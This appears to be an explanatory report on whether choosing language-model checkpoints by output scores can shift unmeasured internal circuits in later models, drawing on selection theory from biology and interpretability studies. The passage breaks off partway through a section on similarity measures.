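# Can choosing AI models by their outputs shape how later models work inside?

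## How does one model generation come from the last, and where does choosing happen?

To develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a developer trains a model, saves copies of it during training, tests the copies, and builds the next model from the one that does best. The tests measure what the copies produce, such as correct answers to mathematics problems or code that runs. They seldom involve looking inside a model to see how it arrives at its answers.

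Suppose a team has ten saved copies, or checkpoints, of a model and gives them all the same test. The team keeps the highest scorer, deletes the other nine and trains the next model to imitate the one it kept. Nobody has examined the inside of any of them. Could the choice still change how the next model works inside, including parts that have nothing to do with the test?

Testing checkpoints and keeping the best one is ordinary practice. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), a study of models that train by imitating other models, compared eight checkpoints from each training set-up on the same 256 problems. It sampled four responses per problem, averaged the results and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, then tested that checkpoint on eight benchmarks. In the case of the ten checkpoints, the winner also becomes the parent of the next model, which raises the question of whether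 the choice shapes how later models work inside.

### What a checkpoint contains

A neural network passes numbers between simple units called artificial neurons, and each connection between two neurons has a strength, or weight. According to *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Quanta Magazine's interview with the Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra, the weights begin as random numbers, and training changes them through trillions of tiny tweaks as the model repeatedly tries to predict the next word of a text. A checkpoint is the full list of weights at one moment.

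Activations are the values that neurons take on while the network processes a particular text. In ordinary use, activations change from one prompt to the next while the weights stay fixed. Saphra gives the example of a neuron that activates when the model is about to produce French. If a researcher raises that neuron's activation, the model produces more French. A circuit is a group of neurons and connections that together perform one identifiable task, such as carrying a digit in addition. An internal trait is any property of weights, activations or circuits that can vary while the measured outputs stay the same.

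Such traits can be very large. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) describes two language models he built from scratch on his own, each with a large lookup table for short runs of text. During training, the gates connecting the table to the rest of the network closed. Deleting the table from the larger model removed 1.77 billion parameters (trainable numbers) but changed the prediction error on unseen text by less than 0.001 nats. Anyone choosing between the two versions by that error would have had almost no reason to prefer either.

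### Adjusting weights and choosing between models

Gradient training works on one model from within. The procedure measures the model's error L on a batch of examples, computes for each weight how the error would change if that weight moved slightly, and then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. In its plainest form the update is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights, ∇L for the list of slopes (one per weight) and η for the size of the step. Practical optimisers refine the rule, but every weight still receives its own correction.

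Selecting between finished checkpoints, unlike training, changes no weights. Given ten checkpoints, θ₁ to θ₁₀, and a test score S, the team keeps the θᵢ with the highest S(θᵢ). That checkpoint still contains everything training left in it, including both useful and useless circuits. Picking one of ten conveys at most log₂10, or about 3.3, bits of information, while a single training step computes a separate number for each of perhaps billions of weights. Selection by itself therefore cannot build or repair a circuit, but it determines which weights the next round of training starts from.

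Developers also choose among answers. In rejection sampling, they have a model write many answers and train on those that pass a check. This is gradient training on filtered data, and it changes the weights. In this report, output-level selection refers only to keeping or discarding whole checkpoints based on what they produce.

### Continued training

The most direct way to make a new model is to keep training the old one. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) formally defines this relation as a tree. The root is a pretrained model, and every other model has exactly one parent, whose weights are fine-tuned (trained further, usually on narrower data) to produce the child's. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes one such case, in which developers further trained two of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models to improve their Southeast Asian language skills while trying to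 preserve their existing reasoning and coding abilities.

Along this route, the weights carry internal traits from one model to the next. Any trait that the further training doesn't overwrite stays, whether or not anyone knows it is there. How much gets overwritten depends on the training recipe. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes one that raises the learning rate again and mixes in a small share of the original data. With this recipe, models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters learned new text with almost no loss of performance on the old. That finding is only about performance, though, and a model could keep an old skill but come to carry it out differently.

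Lines of this kind are now long and have many branches. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on the public platform Hugging Face, including one IBM model with 146 descendants in a tree spanning five generations. They also compared metadata such as licence, language and task labels, and found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, which they attribute to fast changes in a consistent direction. These data don't show whether the models' internal circuits follow the same pattern.

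### Merging

Developers can also combine several models by arithmetic on their weights. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, trained six specialists from one shared checkpoint, for skills such as following instructions, perception and general reasoning. They then averaged all seven sets of weights. With θₛ for the shared checkpoint and φ₁ to φ₆ for the specialists,

θ₀ = (θₛ + φ₁ + … + φ₆) / 7.

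Subtracting θₛ from both sides shows what an average does to inheritance:

θ₀ − θₛ = [(φ₁ − θₛ) + … + (φ₆ − θₛ)] / 7.

Averaging leaves weights that no specialist changed as they were, and shrinks a change that only one specialist made to a seventh of its size. A mechanism may not necessarily shrink in proportion, because the network's response to its weights is not linear. A new circuit might still work at a seventh of the change, or it might do nothing. The dilution was clear in the outputs, where the averaged model recovered 24.1% of what the specialists had gained over the shared checkpoint.

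Developers can merge models partway through a lineage as well as at its end. The Chinese developer DeepSeek merged checkpoints from separate runs of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and started the next runs from the result (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). A trait that arose in one run can therefore pass to models descended from another run.

### Distillation

In distillation, gradient training pushes one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. At each point in a text a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Liang and colleagues had the student write a response and then compared the two models' probabilities at each position, with the loss

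D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)],

where the sum runs over possible next tokens v, p is the student's probability and q the teacher's. The loss is zero when the two agree everywhere. Because the student writes the text, engineers call the method on-policy distillation.

The teacher's weights and circuits are not in the formula, so a trait that passes by this route alone has to pass through q. Developers differ in how much of q they use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which used more than ten teachers to train one student, compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens. Liang and colleagues used the probabilities of the teacher's 32 highest-ranked tokens, plus one combined probability for all the others. *Motif 3* (2026) used a single number per position, the teacher's log probability for the token that the student had written.

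But the student also needs starting weights, and in current practice these are often related to the teacher's. Liang and colleagues report that frontier developers increasingly branch specialists from a shared checkpoint and then consolidate them. Their own student started from the seven-way average above. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) follows a similar plan with five specialists from one base model. A same-start student like these shares internals with its teachers before it trains on any of their outputs. A fresh-start student begins with random weights or weights from an unrelated model, so it can learn from its teachers only through their outputs. How much of the teacher's inner workings either kind of student ends up with is an empirical question.

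The two carriers, weights and output probabilities, also reinforce each other. In Liang and colleagues' general-reasoning domain, the student and specialist initially shared 68.8% of their 32 most likely next tokens, and 75.3% when the student started from the averaged weights. Distillation from that start, combined with the rest of their method, raised the recovered gain from 24.1% to 91.3%, and a short refinement stage raised it to 97.0%. A trait found in such a student could have come through the weights or the probabilities, and we can't tell which from the final model alone.

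### Recipe and data

A new model can inherit from an earlier one without receiving any of its weights. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, with a new architecture, and then applied the post-training procedure it had used for V4. V4.1-Flash therefore inherited a set of training conditions from V4. If those conditions tend to produce a certain circuit, that circuit may arise again in the new model.

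A recipe in this sense is whatever actually ran, which may differ from what its author wrote down. Vollmer meant to reuse the optimiser from his previous model and named it in his configuration file, but the training program never read that setting. As a result, the attention matrices, which govern how the network combines information from different places in a text, trained under a different optimiser for all 804.76 billion tokens of pretraining, and the mistake was not visible in the loss curve. A developer who copied the code would have used this unintended optimiser too, while one who rewrote the program from the configuration file would have used the one Vollmer intended.

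Training recipes can also compete with each other. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) describes an automated search in which one candidate training program succeeded with averaging checkpoints late in training. A separate search then adopted the idea, taking code but not weights from the first. It initially averaged checkpoints from roughly 55–65% of the way through training onward, and later over about the last 20%.

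Data can also pass from one model generation to the next, in a way that overlaps with distillation. DeepSeek trained its model to construct training tasks, and built more tasks from coding sessions with employees and outside partners. Text that a model wrote, or tasks that it designed, may carry traces of that model even when nobody intended a successor to imitate it.

### The points of choice

Teams choose at several places along these routes. Liang and colleagues picked checkpoints within a training run by their scores on a validation set, a set of problems held back from training. A team may also choose which checkpoint serves as teacher, and it is not always the highest scorer. The method in *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) rates each candidate teacher by adding a measure of its task performance to a measure of how easily the current student can approximate it. Early in training,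 ease of imitation mostly determines the choice.

*When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines most of these steps in one loop. It improves a model together with its harness, the surrounding software that supplies prompts and tools. In each round, an AI agent selects or merges checkpoints from an archive to produce candidates. The candidate that scores best on a validation set attempts training tasks, and the system fine-tunes it on the attempts that a checker accepts. The system then compares the current model with the candidate from before and after fine-tuning, and replaces the current model only if one of those versions beats it by a set margin. Because the archive keeps earlier checkpoints, a version that loses one round can still become a parent later, which is impossible if a team deletes the versions it rejects.

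The loop uses task scores and a count of malformed or forbidden tool calls. Both measure output, so a circuit could change from one round to the next without affecting either.

### Three claims about what selection does

The question about the ten checkpoints contains three claims, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that selection changes which internals survive. Suppose three of the ten checkpoints add numbers with circuit A and seven with circuit B, equally well. After one checkpoint is chosen, only its circuit remains in the line. If the scores are unrelated to the circuits, A survives with probability 3/10, and whether it survives is drift, meaning change by chance. If checkpoints with A tend to score higher for any reason, the probability is above 3/10. A single choice is not enough to tell these cases apart. Selection can have this effect only if the candidates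 differ internally to begin with and the difference is preserved in the next model. Ten copies from the last hours of one run may hardly differ.

A bolder claim is that selection changes which internals arise next, including circuits that none of the ten candidates had. Further training starts from the chosen weights, and starting from different weights might produce different circuits. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that small events early in training can push a model in directions from which it cannot recover. This makes the claim somewhat plausible, but a choice between late checkpoints may come after the period when training is this sensitive. A direct test would give the winner and a loser identical further training and compare the circuits that form. The claim is much easier to accept when teams select training recipes instead of weights, because a recipe can affect a model's internals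 only through what forms during training.

The claim that matters most for safety is that selection changes internals unrelated to the test. This could be true in a weak sense just because selection takes a whole checkpoint, so an idle component like Vollmer's table is carried forward if the winner happens to have it. With new candidates, a different idle component might be carried forward. The stronger version is that the unrelated trait moves in a consistent direction because it correlates with the score among the candidates. Animal and plant breeders call this a correlated response. Only many repeated selections could distinguish it from luck, and Saphra points out that companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer. No published experiment appears to have followed the whole loop over several generations while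 measuring the circuits.

Whether a component is "unrelated" has to be tested, because its appearance can mislead. Some image classifiers develop neurons that seem important because they respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Saphra said that performance improved when researchers intervened during training to stop such neurons from forming. A component that looks idle can also turn out to contribute. Deleting the component and measuring again, as Vollmer did with his table, gives better evidence than inspection, though Saphra cautions that even this can mislead when a neuron interacts strongly with the rest of the network.

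## When does choosing on one trait change a trait nobody measured?

Animal and plant breeders choose parents for one trait, such as milk yield, and often find that other traits have shifted in the offspring too. Their equations for these shifts assume very little biology. They apply to parents, offspring and a trait that could in principle be measured, and a team that picks one of ten checkpoints and builds the next model from it has all of these. The equations can't settle whether choosing by test score changes how language models work inside, but they show which quantities would decide this and how large an effect to expect if those quantities had moderate values.

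### The Price equation

In the early 1970s, George Price published an equation for the change in a trait's average between two generations. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it in a few lines. Let parent i have trait value zᵢ and make up a share qᵢ of all parents. Its relative fitness wᵢ is its share of the offspring divided by its share of the parents, so fitness averages 1 across the parents. Its offspring differ from it by Δzᵢ on average, so their average trait value is zᵢ + Δzᵢ.

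The average among the offspring is then Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ), and the average among the parents is Σ qᵢzᵢ. Subtracting one from the other gives

Δz̄ = [Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ] + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ.

Because fitness averages 1, the part in brackets is the mean of the product of w and z minus the product of their means. That is the definition of a covariance, so

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz),

where E stands for the average over all parents. The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. E(wΔz) is the transmission term, the average difference between parents and their offspring, with each parent counted in proportion to its fitness.

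If one of ten checkpoints wins, it has a fitness of 10 and the other nine have 0. Suppose some circuit has an average strength of 5 across the ten, the winner's strength is 7, and the models built from the winner average 6. The covariance is (1/10)(10 × 7) − 5 = 2, and the transmission term is (1/10)(10 × (6 − 7)) = −1. Their sum is 1, so the circuit's average strength rises by 1. The test score isn't part of this sum and only determined which checkpoint won. The circuit's average rises whether or not anybody knows the circuit is there.

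Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that the transmission term covers every cause of change other than selection, including lightning strikes. In a line of models, it would include further training, merging, new data and whatever distillation fails to pass on. It includes only changes to the chosen checkpoint, because the rejected ones have a fitness of zero. If further training produces a circuit in the chosen checkpoint that it would never have produced in the others, the choice of checkpoint caused that circuit, but the effect appears in the transmission term and would be missed by anyone who computed only the covariance.

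Gardner also rewrites the covariance as the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the trait's variance. The selection term is therefore zero if the candidates don't differ in that internal trait, however hard the team selects, or if the trait has no linear association with fitness.

Some biologists think the equation is uninformative. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you have to score one more goal than your opponent, which is true but doesn't help a coach. Frank had also called the equation a mathematical tautology, but he replies that rewriting a quantity in an equivalent form can reveal relations that were hard to see. Gardner accepts that the equation predicts nothing but values it as a definition of selection that holds in any setting. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies the equation to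 songs, which people learn from one another rather than inherit through genes.

The critics have a point that the Price equation can't forecast on its own. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) explains that the equation follows only averages, while the outcome of the next round depends on the full distribution of the trait, so nobody can run it forward from one generation to the next as it stands. Frank answers that every model needs extra assumptions to go further, and that the Price equation makes fewer of them at the start. The equation can therefore give an exact account of a round of checkpoint selection that has already happened. To say anything about the next five rounds, we need assumptions about how much the candidates vary and how much of that variation lasts.

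### Inheritance and correlated traits

Breeders supply those assumptions with the equation

R = h²S,

which Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, calls the classical breeder's equation. S is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of all the candidates. R is the resulting change in the next generation. The heritability h² is the fraction of the trait's variance that comes from genes whose effects simply add up. If the chosen parents are 10 units above average and h² is 0.5, the offspring should be 5 units above the old average.

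An animal's traits correlate with one another. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed how to separate a trait's direct effect on survival from the effects of correlated traits. Before then, Svensson writes, field biologists had typically estimated selection one trait at a time. One of Lande and Arnold's examples used shield bugs that Arnold collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, reports that 39 of the 94 bugs were alive, and that the survivors' thoraxes were only 0.06 standard deviations smaller than the average before the storm.

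The average thorax size barely changed, even though thorax size affected survival. When Lande and Arnold held the other measurements constant, a larger thorax helped a bug survive (an effect of +0.58) and larger wings hurt (−0.74). Bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have large wings (a correlation of 0.71), so the deaths of large-winged bugs lowered the average thorax size by about 0.74 × 0.71 = 0.53. Selection on two other body measurements lowered it by about another 0.12, so the benefit of a large thorax didn't show up in the average. Selection on correlated traits can therefore hold a trait steady when that trait is itself under strong selection, and can also change a trait that isn't under selection at all.

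After a drought in 1977 killed most of the finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, every measured trait had increased among the survivors, including beak length. According to CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits*, an analysis found selection for heavier birds and deeper beaks, but no evidence that beak length had helped birds survive. Beak length may have increased only because it correlated with weight and beak depth. Such an analysis can only correct for measured traits, though. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* notes that predicted evolution often fails to appear, or goes in the opposite direction, because of correlations with unmeasured traits.

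These changes occur among the survivors, within one generation. Whether their offspring also change depends on why the two traits went together in the parents. Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, gives an example in which trait x has a heritability of 0.5 and trait y has a heritability of 0.3. A breeder selects on x, and the chosen parents are also 5 units above average in y. In the offspring, y could rise, fall or stay the same, so multiplying 0.3 by 5 to predict a rise of 1.5 is a mistake. The parents may have been high in y only because a shared circumstance, such as good feeding, raised both traits in the same animals, and offspring don't inherit their parents' feeding.

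What matters is the correlation between the inherited parts of the two traits, r_A. Walsh's formula for the correlated response is

CR_y = i · h_x · h_y · r_A · σ_y,

where i is how far above average the chosen parents are in x, in standard deviations, h_x and h_y are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and σ_y is the standard deviation of y. For many traits at once, Holsinger writes the same relation as Δz̄ = GP⁻¹s. Here s lists, for each trait, the difference between the average of the chosen animals and the average of all the animals before selection, P holds the variances and covariances that anyone can measure on the animals, and G holds those of the inherited parts. In one of Walsh's exercises, applying the single-trait equation to each trait separately predicts a rise of 35.3 in yield, while the full equation predicts 65.1.

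Arnold also used the method to estimate past selection over a much longer period. Garter snakes in inland California have about 16 more body vertebrae and 10 more tail vertebrae than those near the coast. He estimated G from about 1,000 offspring of 100 mothers, then calculated what selection would have produced the difference. He attributed 49% of the difference in tail vertebrae to selection on body vertebrae. Holsinger adds that the method assumes that G stayed constant and that selection caused the entire difference, although isolated populations also drift apart without selection.

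### Ten checkpoints over five generations

Suppose the test scores of ten checkpoints are independent draws from a normal distribution. The highest score will be on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If an unmeasured internal trait correlates 0.3 with the score, the winning checkpoint will on average be 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46 standard deviations above the mean in that trait. If the next generation keeps half of this difference, its average moves by 0.23 standard deviations. Five rounds of the same selection would move the average by about 1.15 standard deviations, which would put the average sixth-generation model above roughly seven in eight of the original candidates in that trait.

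If the correlation is zero, the winner is a random draw with respect to the trait, so the expected shift is zero. But each generation still has only one parent, whose trait value can differ from the average. That difference has a standard deviation of 1, and the successors keep half of it, so each generation adds a random step with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variances of independent steps add, so after five generations the total shift has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √5, or about 1.1. Chance alone typically moves an unselected trait about as far as selection does when the correlation is 0.3.

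This makes a single line of models nearly useless as evidence. With no correlation, the unmeasured trait would still rise by 1.15 standard deviations or more in about 15% of lines over five generations. With a correlation of 0.3, it would end up lower than it began in about 14% of lines. To have an 80% chance of telling the two cases apart at the 5% significance level, a researcher would need around eight independent lines, each selected for five generations. Longer lines also help, because the correlated shift grows in proportion to the number of generations, while the random spread grows only with its square root. After 20 generations, the expected shift would be about 4.6 standard deviations, with a spread of about 2.2.

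All these figures depend on each round producing ten new candidates that are independent of one another and as varied as the previous ten. Checkpoints from the end of a single run don't meet these conditions. If the candidates in later rounds vary only a fifth as much as those in the first, the correlated and random shifts in those rounds also shrink to a fifth of their size. The figures also depend on the correlation staying at 0.3, but retraining could weaken or reverse it. Researchers would need to measure the correlation between a score and an internal trait in a language model, because no general law makes 0.3 a likely value.

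Walsh's trap applies here too, because "keeps half" rests on the assumption that the lasting parts of the score and the trait correlate as strongly as the parts that fade. A checkpoint's score is partly luck with the sampled answers, and some of its internal state is noise that the next few thousand training steps will erase. In the table, the measured correlation is always 0.3 and half the variance of both score and trait lasts. Only the source of the correlation varies.

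| Correlation between the lasting parts | Correlation between the passing parts | Measured correlation | Expected shift per generation | After five generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.46 | +2.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.23 | +1.15 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.23 | −1.15 |

A team that inspected its ten checkpoints and found the correlation of 0.3 would still not know which row applied to it. To find out, it would have to retrain several of the candidates, including some it had rejected, and check whether those with better scores also had successors with more of the trait.

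Choosing the best of 100 checkpoints instead of the best of 10 raises every correlated shift by only about 60%, because the best of 100 lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 10 already lies about 1.5 above it. The information that selection can convey is also limited, to one bit for each halving of the candidates. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of a species in which two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, which is three halvings, or 3 bits. By the same count, five rounds of choosing one checkpoint in ten convey at most about 17 bits. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* derives a related limit for whole populations, where information can't build up faster than the population size multiplied by a measure of the cost of selection.

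Seventeen bits are far too few to specify a circuit, but selection can still make large changes, because a single bit is enough to choose between two models that differ in every weight. The seventeen bits limit how much the test scores can determine about the final model, not how different the candidates are.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), uses a child's toy to explain a related distinction. The toy is a closed cylinder divided into levels by discs, with smaller holes in each lower disc. It contains balls of several sizes, and balls of the same size have the same colour. When the toy is shaken, only the smallest balls, which are green, reach the bottom. There is selection of green balls, because they reach the bottom, but no selection for being green. The toy sorts the balls by size, so a small red ball would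 get through as well.

Selection *of* thus concerns which things get through, and selection *for* concerns which of their properties got them through. The Price equation doesn't separate the two. Okasha (2012) points out in *Emergence, Hierarchy, and Top-Down Causation in Evolutionary Biology*, when discussing selection on groups, that covariance is a statistical notion and not a causal one. In the toy, colour covaries with success just as size does. To find out which property gets the balls through, somebody has to intervene by painting a small ball red and shaking again.

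The same test would work on a checkpoint. Suppose the winner adds numbers with circuit A and most of the losers use circuit B. A researcher could disable A, or replace it with B, and score the checkpoint again. If the score falls, A helped the checkpoint win. If the score stays the same, the checkpoint had A for some other reason. Neither result would show whether A will be more common five generations later, because that depends on whether high scores and circuit A continue to occur together.

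Walsh gives two sources of correlation between inherited traits. One gene may affect both traits (pleiotropy), or the genes for the two traits may happen to occur in the same individuals (linkage disequilibrium). Linkage disequilibrium decays over time because sexual reproduction shuffles genes into new combinations. Copying a checkpoint and training it further involves no such shuffling, so anything that happens to accompany a useful circuit stays with it until later training removes one of them. But a chance association in one selected model shifts a trait only once. For selection to shift the trait in the same direction every round, something has to recreate the association among each new set of candidates.

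Choosing checkpoints by score could easily change an unmeasured trait if both the score and the trait increase with training time. Among ten checkpoints saved during one run, the later ones usually score higher and have more of any trait that grows during training, useful or not. Choosing by score would therefore tend to favor later checkpoints, which have more of those traits. The effect on later models might still be small, because a long next stage of training could produce just as much of the trait from an earlier checkpoint.

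### The farm foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness at Novosibirsk in Siberia, in the best-known attempt to breed for behaviour and see what else changed. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and after him, described it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The founders were 30 males and 100 females from commercial fur farms. Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. When the foxes reached maturity, the team graded them by how they reacted to people and let only the tamest breed, usually no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. The team kept the foxes in cages and didn't train them, so that tameness would reflect their genes and not their upbringing.

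The foxes' behaviour changed quickly. By the sixth generation some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do, and the team added a new top grade for these pups. In the tenth generation 18% of pups reached that grade, and in the twentieth 35%. After 12 generations the foxes' resting level of corticosteroids, hormones involved in the response to stress, was a little over half that of a control group, and by about the thirtieth generation it had halved again. Fear of humans probably depends partly on these hormones, so selecting against fear will tend to lower their levels, and the drop is not a good example of an accidental by-product. It does show that selecting on outward behaviour alone can change the physiology that produces the behaviour.

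The experiment became famous for the foxes' bodily changes. From about the eighth generation, Trut's team saw white patches on the head, floppy ears and curled tails, which also turn up in dogs and other domestic animals. By Trut's figures, a white star on the face occurred in 12.4% of the tame line and 0.71% of ordinary farm foxes, and curled tails in 9.4% and 0.83%. But floppy ears were hardly more common in the tame line, at 0.23% compared with 0.17%.

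Lord, Larson and colleagues (2020), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, objected that the founders were very different from wild foxes. Their ancestors came from fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century, and photographs taken there in the 1920s show spotted, friendly foxes. On this view, several traits credited to Belyaev's selection existed long before it began. Trut and two colleagues replied that the Canadian foxes and the Novosibirsk line were not comparable. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder objected to how Lord and colleagues defined and tested the set of traits that domestication is supposed to produce.

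The foxes' history weakens the popular story that selection for tameness created new traits in a wild animal. But selection for tameness could still have made the white star more common, because a correlated response needs variation that already exists, and a breeder would expect to find spotted ancestors. Chance is a harder problem. Belyaev had only one tame line, so we can't tell a correlated response from drift, or from the effect of a few males who fathered many pups and happened to have white faces. Trut estimated the line's inbreeding coefficient at only 0.02 to 0.07 and thought this too low to explain the new features. That makes drift a less likely explanation for a seventeenfold difference in white stars, but several tame lines bred side by side would have been much better evidence.

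A line of models would drift more by chance than the foxes did. Belyaev's team bred from many animals in each generation, and the average of many parents varies much less by chance than a single parent does. With 100 equally represented parents, the random step in each generation is a tenth as large as with one. Drift is therefore strongest when a team keeps only one checkpoint.

### Steady outputs from changing mechanisms

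In the cases so far, the internal trait changed while the selected one improved. Mechanisms can also change when selection only preserves an output. Developers select this way when they teach a model new languages and reject any version that has lost its old reasoning ability. True and Haag (2001), in *Developmental System Drift and Flexibility in Evolutionary Trajectories*, named the biological version developmental system drift, in which two species keep a trait from their common ancestor while the genes and signals that build it diverge.

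The vulva, the egg-laying organ of nematode worms, is a standard example. *Caenorhabditis elegans* and *Pristionchus pacificus* both form it from corresponding cells in the middle of the body. In *C. elegans*, one cell in the gonad starts the process with a growth-factor signal, while in *P. pacificus* the process relies mainly on Wnt, a different family of signalling proteins. A biologist who compared only the finished organs would have had little reason to suspect this difference.

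An unmeasured trait can change while selection keeps the measured one nearly constant. Suppose an organism multiplies an input by a and then by b, and survives only if the result is close to six times the input. A population can move from a = 2 and b = 3 to a = 1 and b = 6 in small steps, with each change in a offset by a change in b, so that the product stays close to 6. Selection removes organisms whose output is wrong, but it doesn't favor any of the pairs that give the right output.

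Schiffman and Ralph (2022), in *System Drift and Speciation*, worked this out for networks of many interacting genes. In their model x is a list of molecular concentrations, u is the input from the environment and y is the trait that affects survival:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu,  y = Cx.

The matrix A describes how the molecules affect one another, B how the environment affects them, and C how they produce the trait. For any invertible matrix V, replacing A with VAV⁻¹, B with VB and C with CV⁻¹ leaves the trait's response to every environment unchanged. This is because the response to a brief pulse of input is C·exp(At)·B, and after the replacement every V cancels against a V⁻¹. Infinitely many matrices V are possible, and each corresponds to a different set of molecular interactions. Schiffman and Ralph conclude that changes with no effect on fitness should be common, and that a population will drift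 among the equivalent networks at a rate proportional to its genetic variation divided by its effective size (roughly the number of individuals that breed).

The hidden differences affect the output when two populations interbreed. In the arithmetic example, a hybrid that inherits a = 2 from one parent and b = 6 from the other has an output of 12, and one that inherits a = 1 and b = 3 has an output of 3. Both hybrids fail, although their parents were healthy. Schiffman and Ralph estimate that, with realistic values, two separated populations could become substantially incompatible within about as many generations as the effective population size. Averaging the weights of two models carries a similar risk. In this example, averaging gives a = 1.5 and b = 4.5, which produce 6.75 instead of 6, and the error grows as the two mechanisms move further apart.

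Artificial neural networks have exact equivalences of this sort. In many of them, a neuron outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling all the weights into the neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. This only rescales the neuron's output, and the circuit still works the same way. A switch from one method of addition to another would be much more interesting, but the linear theory can't be used to predict how often that happens in a large nonlinear network. Training is also less random than mutation. Gradient descent may produce some of the equivalent mechanisms more often than others, in which case separate lines of models could drift towards the same one.

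## How much do models that behave alike differ inside?

Selection can change an internal trait only if the candidates differ in it, so its effect depends on how much the mechanisms behind similar scores vary. In principle, they can vary without limit. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) points out that infinitely many algorithms match any given one on a finite set of inputs, and every benchmark is finite. But training reaches only some of these algorithms, and may reach a few far more often than the rest, so researchers have to measure how much real models differ.

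The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same outputs from the same inputs. As *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) explains, he called them strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and functional architecture. Equal benchmark scores don't establish even weak equivalence, because two models can each get 80% of the questions right but miss different ones.

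### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out test data. They retrained models with different random seeds, which set chance elements of training such as the starting weights, and then gave them harder tests. Image classifiers that were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs differed much more on photographs with altered contrast or pixelation. Models that detect eye disease varied more on images from a camera type missing from their training data.

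The models must already have differed internally when they passed the ordinary test. But the harder tests also measured outputs, so they couldn't show what the difference was.

### Two ways to add

Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas found an internal difference of this kind in small networks they trained on modular addition (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023). In modular addition, sums wrap around as hours do, so 7 + 8 = 3 on a 12-hour clock. They found two algorithms, both of which start by placing the numbers on a circle. For modulus p, the number a sits at angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number.

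The clock algorithm adds the angles. On an ordinary clock face 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Their sum is 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, where 3 is. The network has only the sines and cosines of the two angles to work with, so it has to multiply them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

A matching formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c in proportion to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

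The pizza algorithm averages the two points. The point halfway between 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 225°. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in exactly the opposite direction, at 45°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. These lines divide the circle like the cuts in a pizza. The score for c is

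|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When a and b are nearly opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre, so all the answers get similar scores. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another.

A team that selected these networks by accuracy would have no reason to prefer either algorithm, but it could tell them apart by also looking at the scores, because a pizza network is less confident about some pairs of numbers than others. A network's design strongly influenced which algorithm it learned. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those whose attention gave every input equal weight tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Ten checkpoints of one network would therefore be less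 likely to include both algorithms than ten networks of different designs.

### What each method can establish

Researchers fully understood these two algorithms because the networks were tiny. For larger models, they rely on methods that give only a partial understanding, mainly probes, similarity measures and ablations.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, for example to tell whether a word is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

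Similarity measures compare the activations of two models on the same inputs. For centred kernel alignment (CKA), researchers first tabulate how similar each input's activations are to every other input's in one model, and then do the same for the other model. With K and L for the two tables, after centring,

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

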